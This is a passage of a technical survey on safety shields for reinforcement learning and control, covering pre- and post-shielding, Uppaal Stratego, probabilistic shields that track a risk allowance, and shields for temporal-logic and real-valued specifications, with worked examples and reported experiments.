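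Sampled shields can err in the opposite direction, by allowing unsafe actions. If such an action saves money, the best policy the shield allows may be unsafe, and better learning then makes violations more likely.

Convergence also fails if the specification depends on history that the learner cannot observe. In the hot-water tank, a valve that has just opened must stay open for two more seconds. With 90 litres in the tank and the valve open, the controller may be free to close it or may have to let in up to 4 more litres. These situations have different expected returns, but a learner that observes only the level and the valve's setting stores one value for both. That value depends on how often the current policy reaches each situation, so the process the learner observes is not an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner observes the shield's state as well as the plant's,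 and prove convergence on the product of the two. For an invariant, the learner needs no extra information if the plant's current state determines the shield's state. This holds for the grid shields of Brorholt and colleagues, because the plant's state determines the grid cell.

The shield must also stay the same throughout training, because changing it changes the MDP that the learner is solving. Könighofer and colleagues include this condition when they state that learning converges.

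The convergence proof applies to learners that store their estimates in a table, but most practical learners use neural networks. A network that adjusts its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and the standard proof does not allow for this. The safety proof still holds because it does not depend on how the learner works. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to steer a car around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. The experiment does not show how close either policy was to optimal.

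### Shielding before or after the choice

The argument applies directly to a pre-shield, but the learning algorithm has to accept the set $\mathcal{S}(s)$. Könighofer and colleagues name two common deep learning methods for which masked versions exist, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization. At each step, a masked version also receives the actions that the shield blocks, and it chooses among the others. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without a masked version.

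A post-shield needs no cooperation from the algorithm, so it also works for a finished policy that no longer learns. During training, however, it raises the question of which action should get the credit. Suppose the small tank is at level 5 with the pump off, the learner asks for "on", and the shield executes "off". The reward that comes back is the result of "off", and the learner should record it there. For the action that it had asked for, Alshiekh and colleagues consider two rules:

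- The learner records a punishment for "on". It then learns to avoid the action without ever having caused a violation.
- The learner records the same reward for "on" as for "off". At level 5, "on" becomes another name for "off", and the final policy may well ask for it.

Under either rule, the shield has to stay in place after training because the final policy may still request unsafe actions. The second rule is harmless in a table, where each level has its own entry. It could cause errors in a neural network, which may apply the value of "on" at level 5 to level 3, where the pump actually switches on.

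Convergence under a post-shield requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. The rule may be random and may depend on the plant's state, the shield's state and the action the learner requested, but its probabilities must not change over time. Otherwise the same request in the same state would have different outcome probabilities early and late in training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. If all the actions on a list of three are unsafe, the learner can make four updates in one step, one for each requested action and one for the action the shield executes instead. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that submitted three actions and received no punishments found the shortest path, while the others settled on longer ones. With unlimited training, all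 of them should find the best path if the punishments do not distort the values of safe actions, so the credit rule matters mainly when training time is limited.

Shields often shorten training. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone, which the shield's model treats as an opponent, flew nearby. The pre-shielded learner never collided, and it converged much faster than the unshielded learner because the shield handled the hardest part of the task. The unshielded learner reached a similar reward only after many collisions. The researchers add that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states may help a learner generalise.

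In the Aalborg experiments, "post-shield" refers more narrowly to a shield that corrects only the finished policy, after the learner has trained without one. None of the convergence results applies here, because the learner has optimised the MDP without the shield. In the scheduling problem, an unshielded learner without penalties always picks the cheap option. Suppose a post-shield then replaces each unsafe choice with a random safe one. When the first step took between 70 and 90 units, the post-shield picks the medium or the fast option with equal probability, and the expected cost rises from 204 to 215.

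### Cruise control and four other models

In that example, a better replacement rule would recover the whole loss because the controller decides only once, but in most control problems an early decision determines which options remain later. Brorholt and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 on a cruise control problem, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Both cars can accelerate, keep their speed or decelerate. The learner trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10 for a crash, and the post-shield then corrected its policy.

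When a post-shield has to intervene, several safe actions may be available. Brorholt and colleagues compared choosing among them at random with three rules. One rule minimises the number of interventions, another minimises the cost, and the third takes the safe action with the best value under the trained policy. They used another 4,000 episodes to optimise the replacements.

| Controller | Cost | Interventions |
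|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | none |

The pre-shielded car's cost is 39 per cent lower than with random replacement and 36 per cent lower than with the best post-shield. The other replacement rules change the cost by at most about 5 per cent relative to random replacement. (Brorholt and colleagues report a 1.1 per cent fall for the policy's own preference, but their cost figures show a rise.) Minimising interventions raised the car's cost, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of the harm they do.

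Their explanation is that the unshielded learner may have built its strategy around unsafe behaviour. The post-shield can block each unsafe action, but the rest of the policy still depends on those actions being available. A pre-shielded learner has never had those actions, so it learns a policy that doesn't depend on them.

The same pattern appears in the other four models: the random walk, the bouncing ball, a power converter and an oil pump. Brorholt and colleagues trained unshielded learners on each model with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeated each training run ten times. With low penalties, the unshielded policies had the lowest costs of all the controllers but violated the safety requirement. Higher penalties reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. Among the shielded controllers, those with a pre-shield performed better than those with a post-shield. The cruise-control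 table comes from a single penalty setting, and a learner trained with a higher penalty might have needed fewer corrections. The experiments also don't compare pre-shields with post-shields that are active during training, for which the convergence argument does hold.

### Uppaal Stratego

The learner in these experiments was Uppaal Stratego, the Uppaal tool that combines synthesis, learning and statistical model checking. Its method dates from the 2014 paper by David and colleagues. They proved that a timed game with a deadline has a unique most permissive strategy, provided that a winning strategy exists, that the game has a clock which never resets, and that no run fits infinitely many steps into a finite time. Their method starts from this strategy:

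1. Uppaal Tiga computes the most permissive strategy that meets the deadline.
2. A simulator produces runs in which the controller chooses at random among the allowed actions.
3. The learner keeps the runs with the lowest cost and fits a new policy to the choices made in them.
4. The simulator estimates the cost of the new policy. After too many attempts without improvement, the learner goes back to random choices so as not to get stuck.

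On the scheduling problem, three ways of fitting the policy gave estimated costs of 203.7, 205.2 and 206.3, against an optimum of 204. The lowest estimate is below the optimum only because it is an average over 2,000 random runs. Choosing randomly among the allowed actions gave a cost of 404.

A year later, *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) applied the approach to a car, and Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* documents the model. In the model, the controlled car and the car in front each choose an acceleration once a second. The controlled car chooses first, so the car in front can respond in the worst possible way. A car that accelerates and brakes at random has about an 85 per cent chance of crashing within 100 seconds.

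For the safety game, the modellers replaced the differential equations with whole-number speeds and distances. This is exact at the decision points because acceleration is constant between them, so the distance can be calculated from the average of the old and new speeds. Uppaal Tiga then computed a strategy that keeps the cars more than 5 units apart. That strategy alone is safe but useless for driving, since it also allows the car to never set off or to reverse away. Learning under it to minimise the accumulated distance cut the average distance from 138 to 24. The difference in speed between the cars, which had ranged from $-22$ to 30, stayed between $-4$ and 4.

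*SOS* (2019) describes the general workflow for a hybrid MDP. The user drops the probabilities to obtain a timed game, Uppaal Tiga solves the game for the safety specification, and the learner optimises the cost in the original hybrid MDP with only the safe actions available. The main weakness is that a person had to design the timed game by hand for a system like the car. The 2023 grid method avoids this work by sampling the hybrid model directly, and Uppaal Coshy has since made the method available as a single query.

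### How Stratego learns

Keeping only the lowest-cost runs turned out to be a flaw. If one action has a cost of 0 or 100 with equal probability and another always has a cost of 10, the lowest-cost runs are all ones in which the first action happened to cost 0. The learner therefore comes to prefer the first action, even though its expected cost is 50. Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, attribute the failures of the 2014 algorithms to this kind of optimistic bias and replace them with two methods that learn from every run.

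Both methods divide the state space into regions, separately for each action, and start with one region that covers everything. The simpler method is a form of Q-learning that stores an expected cost $Q_a(\nu)$ for each action $a$ and region $\nu$. After a step with cost $C$ from region $\nu$ to a state in region $\nu'$, the learner sets

$$Q_a(\nu) \leftarrow \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{F}\Bigr)Q_a(\nu) + \frac{1}{F}\Bigl(C + \min_{a'} Q_{a'}(\nu')\Bigr),$$

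where $F$ counts the visits to the region up to a fixed cap. The next state may lie in a different region for each action $a'$, and the minimum uses the region that belongs to that action.

For every region, the learner also keeps statistics on possible cuts along each variable. When the costs on the two sides of a cut differ clearly and persistently, the learner splits the region there, so the grid becomes fine only where costs vary. The other method, M-learning, estimates the transition probabilities and costs between regions and computes the values from those estimates.

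*CommonUppRoad* (2024), a framework that uses Uppaal to plan the motion of autonomous vehicles, describes the resulting policy as one decision tree per action, the same form as a compressed shield. In each state, the controller looks up each action's value in that action's tree and takes the action with the best value.

Jaeger and colleagues trained each method 50 times on the ball, without a shield and with a budget of 10,000 runs. The median cost was 39 for M-learning, 40 for Q-learning and 160 for the 2014 algorithms. With three balls, the medians were 250, 128 and 9,283. On a motorway with three other cars, however, the 2014 algorithms did best, with a median of 6, compared with 8 for Q-learning and 14 for M-learning.

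### How close the result is to the optimum

The evidence for calling Stratego "near-optimal" is mostly experimental. David and colleagues state that their 2014 method converges to the optimum if the controller always either acts at once or waits for the environment to move, but that it gives no estimate of how far a policy is from the optimum. On three small scheduling problems for which another group had computed the exact optimum, the method found the same policies in less than 70 seconds, compared with 176 to 8,548 seconds for the exact computation. In 2019, however, Jaeger and colleagues saw no sign of convergence on the ball example.

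Their 2019 paper proves two theorems about regions. The first applies to any division of the state space into finitely many regions that each lie entirely inside or outside the goal. For each region, action and successor region, the theorem uses the smallest and largest transition probability and cost over all states in the region. Assuming the most favourable values in these ranges gives a lower bound on the optimal expected cost, and assuming the least favourable gives an upper bound. In a small example with a single clock and three regions, the bounds are 23.6 and 152, while the best policy found by learning has a cost of about 48. The bounds are so far apart that three regions are far too few for a useful estimate.

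By the second theorem, the bounds converge to the optimum as the regions shrink to points, if the number of steps is limited and the transition densities and costs are continuous. Jaeger and colleagues consider all their case studies to meet these conditions, although the ball's response to a hit changes abruptly at the minimum height.

Neither theorem covers Stratego's learning method. The bounds require the smallest and largest transition probabilities, which no algorithm can compute for stochastic hybrid systems in general, so Stratego learns from simulated runs instead. The paper leaves open whether Stratego's way of splitting regions converges. The experiments also capped $F$ at 2, so each sample after the first makes up half of the updated estimate. When costs are random, such an estimate never settles, because the step size does not keep shrinking as the convergence proof for Q-learning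 requires.

The bounds can still be used to check a finished policy. In *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes*, Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues (2020) computed them for the regions that Stratego had learned on the random walk. The comparison supported the basic design of the learning method but revealed inaccuracies in the learned costs. Jaeger and colleagues state that the learning gives no hard guarantee of how far a policy's cost is from the optimum.

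The 2025 paper on Uppaal Coshy demonstrates the whole sequence on the bouncing ball. Brorholt and colleagues first let Stratego minimise the number of hits over 120 seconds, with neither a shield nor a penalty. It learned to make practically no hits, and the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. They then synthesised the shield, compressed it and simulated a controller that chose randomly among the actions the shield allowed. It kept the ball in play but hit it far more often than necessary.

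The policy learned under the compressed shield averaged 34.6 ± 0.6 hits at 99 per cent confidence, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs. The policy chooses its actions using only height and velocity. An optimal policy for a 120-second run would also use the remaining time, since a hit in the last second is wasted unless the shield requires it. Brorholt and colleagues give no lower bound on the number of hits, so we don't know how many fewer hits an optimal policy would make.

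## Shields that allow a bounded probability of failure

A shield that rules out failure needs a nonempty winning region, and rare disturbances can make that region empty. Suppose the pump of the small tank raises the level by 1 or 2 per step as before, but by 4 in a surge, which happens in one step out of a million. The safety game takes no account of probability, so no state is winning. Yet with a controller that switches the pump on only at level 1, and off as soon as the switching rule permits, the tank overflows only if two surges come in a row. If surges are independent and a step takes a second, this happens on fewer than one day in forty million.

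For such systems the requirement becomes a bound $p$ on the probability of failure:

$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{the run ever reaches an unsafe state}) \le p.$$

If a run never ends, the tank eventually overflows under every policy. A bound below 1 on the probability of failure can therefore be met only if the run has a limited length, which a step counter in the state can express, or if the system can reach a safe state and stay there. As in the safety game, every other safety formula can be reduced to this form using its automaton.

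### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Let $\beta(s)$ be the smallest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and otherwise

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. If several functions solve this equation, $\beta$ is the smallest. The sum on the right is the risk of action $a$, which is the probability of failure if the controller takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An obvious shield allows an action if its risk is at most some threshold.

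This rule does not bound the total risk. Suppose a machine makes two decisions, each between a slow mode that never fails and a fast mode that fails with probability 0.1. The calculated risk of "fast" is 0.1 both times, because the calculation assumes that every later choice is "slow". With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows "fast" twice, and the machine fails with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. With ten decisions, the probability is about 0.65. A lower threshold would forbid the fast mode, although using it once is acceptable. Whether "fast" is acceptable at the second decision depends on the first, so the shield must keep a record of the risk already taken.

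Early probabilistic shields nevertheless used thresholds of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) obtained the probabilities from probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely an MDP is to satisfy a temporal-logic formula. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) moved the computation to run time. For example, while a service robot drives down a corridor, the shield computes the risk, over a fixed number of future steps, of each route the robot could take at the end.

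*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) lists the limits of this method. The analysis has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the robot may have to wait for it, and a short look-ahead can let the robot enter a state where every action is risky. In most of the paper's experiments with the game Snake, policies trained with the shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one.

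The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* still uses a fixed threshold for each action's risk. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

### Making the remaining risk part of the state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves the problem with a three-step construction that adds the remaining risk allowance to the state.

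1. Compute an upper bound $u$ on $\beta$. The usual method, value iteration, starts from 0 in all safe states and applies the equation for $\beta$ repeatedly, but if it stops early the result is too low. The shield needs numbers that are never too low, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also gives upper bounds. The function $u$ must in addition satisfy $\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s') \le u(s)$.
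2. Replace each state $s$ by pairs $(s,b)$, where the allowance $b$ lies between $u(s)$ and 1. The run starts with allowance $p$. If $u$ exceeds $p$ in the initial state, a tighter bound may help, and if $\beta$ itself exceeds $p$ there, no policy meets the requirement.
3. In each state $(s,b)$, let the learner choose a probability $d(a)$ for every action and an allowance $b'(s') \ge u(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

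$$\sum_a d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b'(s') \le b.$$

The average allowance after the step then never exceeds the allowance before it. An unsafe state has $u = 1$, so reaching it uses up an allowance of 1. The learner always has at least one choice, because it can take the action that minimises the sum in step 1 and set $b' = u$.

With $p = 0.1$, the two-decision machine behaves as it should. If the learner picks "fast" first, the condition $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\,b' \le 0.1$ forces $b' = 0$, so the second decision must be "slow". If it picks "slow" first, the whole allowance of 0.1 is left and the second decision can be "fast". If it picks each option with probability 0.5 at the first decision, it keeps an allowance of about 0.053, enough to pick "fast" with probability 0.53 at the second.

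Because the allowance limits expected cost, the learner has more freedom than it would under a limit on the cost of each run. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between an action that costs 1 and earns 1 and an action that does neither, under an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The best policy takes each action half of the time. A classical shield forbids the costly action, and so does a method that subtracts costs already incurred from the limit, because any run with that action exceeds 0.5. If the next state is random, the learner can also give a large allowance to a state where risk increases reward and none to a state where it doesn't.

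### The safety and optimality theorems

The first theorem states that every policy that depends only on the pair $(s,b)$ meets the bound $p$. An induction shows why. Let $f_n(s,b)$ be the probability of failure within $n$ steps. For $n=0$ it is 1 in an unsafe state, where $b$ is also 1, and 0 elsewhere, so $f_0(s,b) \le b$. If $f_n \le b$ holds in all states, then

$$f_{n+1}(s,b) = \sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,f_n(s',b'(s')) \le \sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b'(s') \le b.$$

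The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and the run starts with $b = p$.

As with absolute safety, the proof does not depend on how good the learner is, so the bound already applies during training. But it applies to each run separately, so a thousand training runs with $p = 0.01$ may include ten failures on average. For $p = 0$, the construction gives almost the same shield as that of Alshiekh and colleagues.

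The second theorem is that if $u$ equals $\beta$ exactly, the best policy in the enlarged MDP achieves the highest expected discounted return of all policies that meet the bound, including those that use the whole history. Memory can matter because the return discounts later rewards, while a late failure counts as much as an early one, but the allowance contains everything about the past that the policy needs.

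With an approximate $u$, the best return approaches this optimum as $u$ approaches $\beta$, provided that some policy fails with probability strictly below $p$ (Slater's condition). Without this condition, $p$ may equal the minimum failure probability, and any overestimate in the initial state then leaves no shield. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to calculate how much a given error in $u$ reduces the return.

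A probabilistic shield needs the probabilities of the safety-relevant transitions, whereas a worst-case shield needs only a list of the possible ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where these probabilities are unknown. *ProSh* uses no model and estimates the minimal expected cost from experience. This weakens its guarantee, because the bound on the cost depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove optimality only for deterministic environments.

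### Experiments with the risk allowance

The enlarged MDP has infinitely many states, because $b$ is a real number, and infinitely many choices. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reduce the choices by considering only the corners of the set of permitted action distributions. For given next allowances, a distribution is permitted exactly when it satisfies a single linear inequality, so each corner mixes at most two actions. A neural network can therefore output the next allowances and a pair of actions, and the shield computes the mixture. They train the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

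| Task | States in the safety model | Training steps | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 25,000 | 5% |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 200,000 | 1% |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 500,000 | 1% |

In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty but must not use the fast connection in more than half of the steps. In the grid tasks, the agent has to avoid bombs or lava, and on each move it has a 4 or 10 per cent chance of slipping in a random direction. For Pacman, the safety model leaves out the coins because tracking them would greatly increase the number of states.

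The shielded learner stayed within the bound throughout training in every task. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it came close to the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but was much slower on the bridge tasks because the unshielded agent walks straight across the lava while the shielded one has to find a detour. Two established methods for constrained learning, CPO and a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty during training, learned to respect the constraint, but neither earned good rewards across the tasks.

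These are all finite models with known probabilities. When a grid divides a continuous state space into cells, states in the same cell generally have different transition probabilities, so the construction would need ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

### Shielding a controller that declares nothing

The risk allowance requires a learner that can output an allowance for every possible next state. A finished controller cannot do that, so its shield receives only the run so far and the controller's next choice. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no such shield both makes every controller safe and leaves every safe controller unchanged.

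Their example for a bound of 0.5 starts with a random move to state A or state B, each with probability one half. Both states offer a harmless action and one that certainly leads to failure. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states fails half of the time, which is acceptable, but a controller that takes it in both always fails. When a run reaches A and the controller chooses the dangerous action, a shield cannot distinguish the acceptable controller from the unacceptable one, because they differ only in B, which this run never visits. A shield that blocks the action therefore interferes with a safe controller, while a shield that allows it in both A and B also allows the unsafe controller.

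Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields, each with one full guarantee and one weaker one. The optimistic shield assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible on all the branches that the run did not take. It adds up the incurred risk

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - \beta(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $h_k$ is the run up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest failure probability still achievable after the choice $d_k$. The shield allows choices as long as this sum does not exceed $p - \beta(s_0)$, and otherwise restricts the controller to the safest actions.

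This shield never interferes with a safe controller. It also gives the right answer on the two-decision machine, since a first "fast" adds 0.1 and a second would add $0.9 \cdot 0.1$, taking the total over the bound. In the example with A and B, however, the dangerous action adds $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ in either state, so the shield allows it in both and the controller always fails.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other branches. It adds up how much safer the controller's choices have been than the worst possible ones, and allows risky choices only once this sum reaches the worst-case failure probability minus $p$. This makes every controller safe, but it may also block choices of a controller that was already safe. On the two-decision machine, the shield blocks "fast" as the first choice because the controller might choose "fast" again, but it allows "fast"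 after "slow".

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues prove that one exists for every MDP and every bound. In the example, a saturated shield can allow the dangerous action in A with probability up to $r$ and in B with probability up to $1-r$. The 2025 construction would let a learner choose these limits, whereas here the shield fixes them.

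No algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, but such a shield can be built incrementally. The construction starts with only the safest actions, then goes through recorded choices and adds each one if the shield remains safe with it. The updates can be made offline from a log or online between runs. Updating during a run would be unsafe, because the updates would add the dangerous action in A during runs that reached A and in B during runs that reached B, so the controller would always fail.

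The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone. Its controller ignores safety and fails with probability 0.240 without a shield. Each entry gives the failure probability and the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed.

| Bound | Safest actions only | Threshold on each action | Built online | Built offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.009, 21% | 0.010, 22% |
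| 0.05 | 0.000, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.049, 25% | 0.050, 26% |
| 0.20 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |

The threshold shield either behaves almost like the strictest shield or blocks nothing and violates the bound. An exception was a larger drone map with a bound of 0.20, where it allowed 92 per cent of choices at a failure probability of 0.139, while the offline shield allowed 74 per cent. However, its definition does not guarantee such a result. The pessimistic shield was as strict as the classical one in these tests, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the threshold shield.

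The shields store individual histories, so they needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, far more than a small microcontroller has. The slowest answered about 700 queries per second, which is fast enough for a pump that switches every few seconds.

### Requirements on future prospects

A bound on the total probability of failure allows some runs to enter states where failure is almost certain, as long as few do. A designer may also want to keep the system out of states where failure is likely, for instance because a human would have to take over there. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this requirement. Under a given policy, the PCTL formula $\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}(\varphi)$ holds in a state if runs from that state satisfy $\varphi$ with probability at least $q$, and $\varphi$ may itself contain such formulas.

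Continuing PCTL (CPCTL) is a part of this logic that Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) introduced in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*. Its formulas are basic statements $a$, their negations, conjunctions, and probability statements of the form

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}\bigl(\Phi_1\,\mathbf{W}\,(\Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2)\bigr).$$

The operator $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever. Because $\Phi_1$ appears on both sides, it must still hold when $\Phi_2$ becomes true. CPCTL has no "or" or "next", but it does include $\mathbf{G}\,\Phi$, which is $\Phi\,\mathbf{W}\,\text{false}$, so the plain bound on failure can be written as $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1-p}(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe})$.

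Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built the first shield for this logic in *SC2* and tested it on the requirement

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}\bigl(\mathbf{G}\;\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.6}(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{unsafe})\bigr).$$

With probability at least $q$, the run must never enter a state from which the chance of staying safe forever is below 60 per cent.

Minimising the total risk is not always the best way to meet such a requirement. Ohlmann and colleagues give an example with an inner threshold of 7/12, in which the safest policy avoids failure with probability 3/4 but keeps only half of its runs in states with good prospects, while another policy keeps two thirds there. This can happen when the safest policy sends half of its runs to a harmless state and half to a state with an even chance of failure, while the second sends two thirds to the harmless state and one third to certain failure. The second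 policy fails more often, but fewer of its runs enter a state with poor prospects.

The shield in *SC2* generalises the risk allowance. Where the earlier state had one number $b$, the new one has a counter for each probability statement, which is a lower bound on the probability that the statement's condition will hold from there on. For the nested requirement there are two counters, $\nu_1$ for staying safe and $\nu_2$ for staying in states with good prospects. For each action and each possible next state, the learner chooses new counters $\nu_1'$ and $\nu_2'$ such that

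$$\nu_i \le \sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu_i'(a,s'), \qquad i = 1,2.$$

The counter $\nu_1$ must be 0 in unsafe states, and $\nu_2$ must be 0 wherever $\nu_1$ is below 0.6. The run starts with $\nu_2 \ge q$. The shield replaces the single number $u(s)$ with a set of counter pairs, each achievable by a single policy, because raising one counter may lower the other. Ohlmann and colleagues compute such sets by value iteration. Every pair their algorithm adds is achievable, and the algorithm finds a satisfying policy whenever the formula would remain satisfiable with slightly higher thresholds. For the full safety part of PCTL, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide if a satisfying policy exists.

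Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits satisfies the formula and that, if the stored sets are complete, the best permitted policy has the highest return of any policy that satisfies the formula. A further theorem covers random mixtures of permitted choices, which training needs because the learner explores by choosing at random. If the neural network proposes a forbidden choice, the implementation blends it with a permitted one until the result satisfies the conditions.

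The shield was tested with $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$ on media streaming, a 15-by-15 bomb grid and two sizes of Pacman, the larger of which has over 100,000 states. The published curves show only the reward, since the shield's construction guarantees that the constraint is satisfied. They include no competing method because no other method enforces such formulas during training.

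## Specifications with deadlines, repeated tasks and real-valued signals

A robot may have to recharge regularly, reach a region within a time limit and change speed without jerks. None of these requirements is an invariant of the robot's position, because the same position can be acceptable or not depending on what happened before. Write $\mathbf{F}_{[0,n]}\,\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ holds now or at one of the next $n$ steps", and $u_t$ for the motor command at step $t$. The requirements are then

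$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,90]}\,\text{charger}, \qquad \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{region}, \qquad \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(|u_{t+1}-u_t| \le \delta\bigr).$$

The recharging rule, the time limit and the rule against jerks are all safety properties, because any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The robot breaks the recharging rule once it goes 91 steps in a row without reaching a charger. A missed time limit can be detected at step 60, and a jerk after two commands. Without its deadline, the recharging rule becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$, which requires the robot to reach a charger infinitely often and is a liveness property.

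The safety games of the earlier sections can handle deadlines. A counter for the steps since the last charge turns the recharging rule into an invariant, just as tracking the time since the last switch did for the pump. But this counter has 91 safe values, and the time limit needs a clock with 61 values and a flag for success, so they multiply the number of states by more than 5,000. *RECREG* (2026) applies recovery-based shielding, which the next section covers, to safety rules that a finite automaton can check.

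### From true or false to real numbers

The shields that Bloem and colleagues designed for circuits correct true-or-false signals. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends these shields to real-valued signals such as $\mu$, the relative error of the air–fuel ratio in an engine. In power mode, $|\mu|$ must stay below 0.2. After a change from power to normal mode, it must stay below 0.02 until power mode returns.

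Replacing each comparison with a true-or-false variable and computing an ordinary shield can produce corrections that no real value satisfies. Let $B_1$ stand for $|\mu| < 0.2$ and $B_2$ for $|\mu| < 0.02$, and suppose the engine has just changed to normal mode with $\mu = 0.25$, so both variables are false. The rule for normal mode concerns only $B_2$, so a shield that interferes as little as possible makes $B_2$ true and leaves $B_1$ false. This repair is logically correct, but it would require $|\mu|$ to be both at least 0.2 and below 0.02.

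One could reject such an answer at run time and ask for another, but the shield has to respond within the same clock cycle and nothing limits the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues instead rule out impossible answers during synthesis, by adding two automata to the safety game:

- The feasibility automaton marks combinations of output values that no real number satisfies, and the shield must never produce them.
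- The relaxation automaton marks combinations that the shield can never receive, such as an impossible value of $\mu$ or a clock that runs backwards. The shield needs no response to these, which leaves it more freedom elsewhere.

The resulting shield outputs truth values for which a real number always exists. At run time, a linear-programming solver finds one. Any number between $-0.2$ and 0.2 satisfies the rule for power mode, so after a series of values near 0.15 the solver could return $-0.19$, and the component that receives the signal would see a violent swing. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for the value closest to the average of the last $N$ values:

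$$\min\;\Bigl|\,\mu_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mu_{i-k}\Bigr|.$$

This is a preference among correct values, so unlike the smoothness formula above, it cannot be violated. If the average is 0.15 and the limit suddenly drops to 0.02, the corrected signal still jumps. A hard limit of $\delta = 0.05$ on each change would prevent the jump, but the shield would have to keep $|\mu|$ below 0.07 throughout power mode in case the mode changed. The original engine benchmark avoids the problem by allowing a settling time before the tighter limit applies.

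The shield also contains no model of the engine. It corrects the value that other components receive but does not change the mixture in the cylinders. It is therefore useful against a faulty signal, but there is no guarantee that a physical system can follow the correction.

Wu and colleagues built 13 shields for seven applications, including cruise control, blood glucose control and drones. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds. A shield responded within a microsecond when it had nothing to correct, and within half a millisecond otherwise. To save time, the shield first predicts the corrected value by regression and calls the solver only if the prediction breaks a rule. The time saved is uncertain, because in four of the 13 cases the prediction step took longer than solving the constraints. In a driving simulation, the researchers introduced an error that would have made a car accelerate while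 another car was crossing its path. The shield kept the car stationary and prevented a collision.

Whether a correction exists can also depend on the current input. Wu and colleagues keep a combination of output values only if it has a solution for every input. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) groups inputs by which combinations are possible for them, so the shield can use a combination wherever it works. In the paper's example, the environment picks a whole number $x$ and the controller a whole number $y$ at each step. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must exceed 9; if $x$ is at least 10, $y$ must not exceed $x$. When $x$ is 5 and then 10, the only correct $y$ at the later step is 10, so the shield replaces a proposed 11 with 10. Where several corrections are possible, the shield can return the one closest to the controller's choice. If no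 shield exists, the designer has to find out which requirements conflict. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses this problem.

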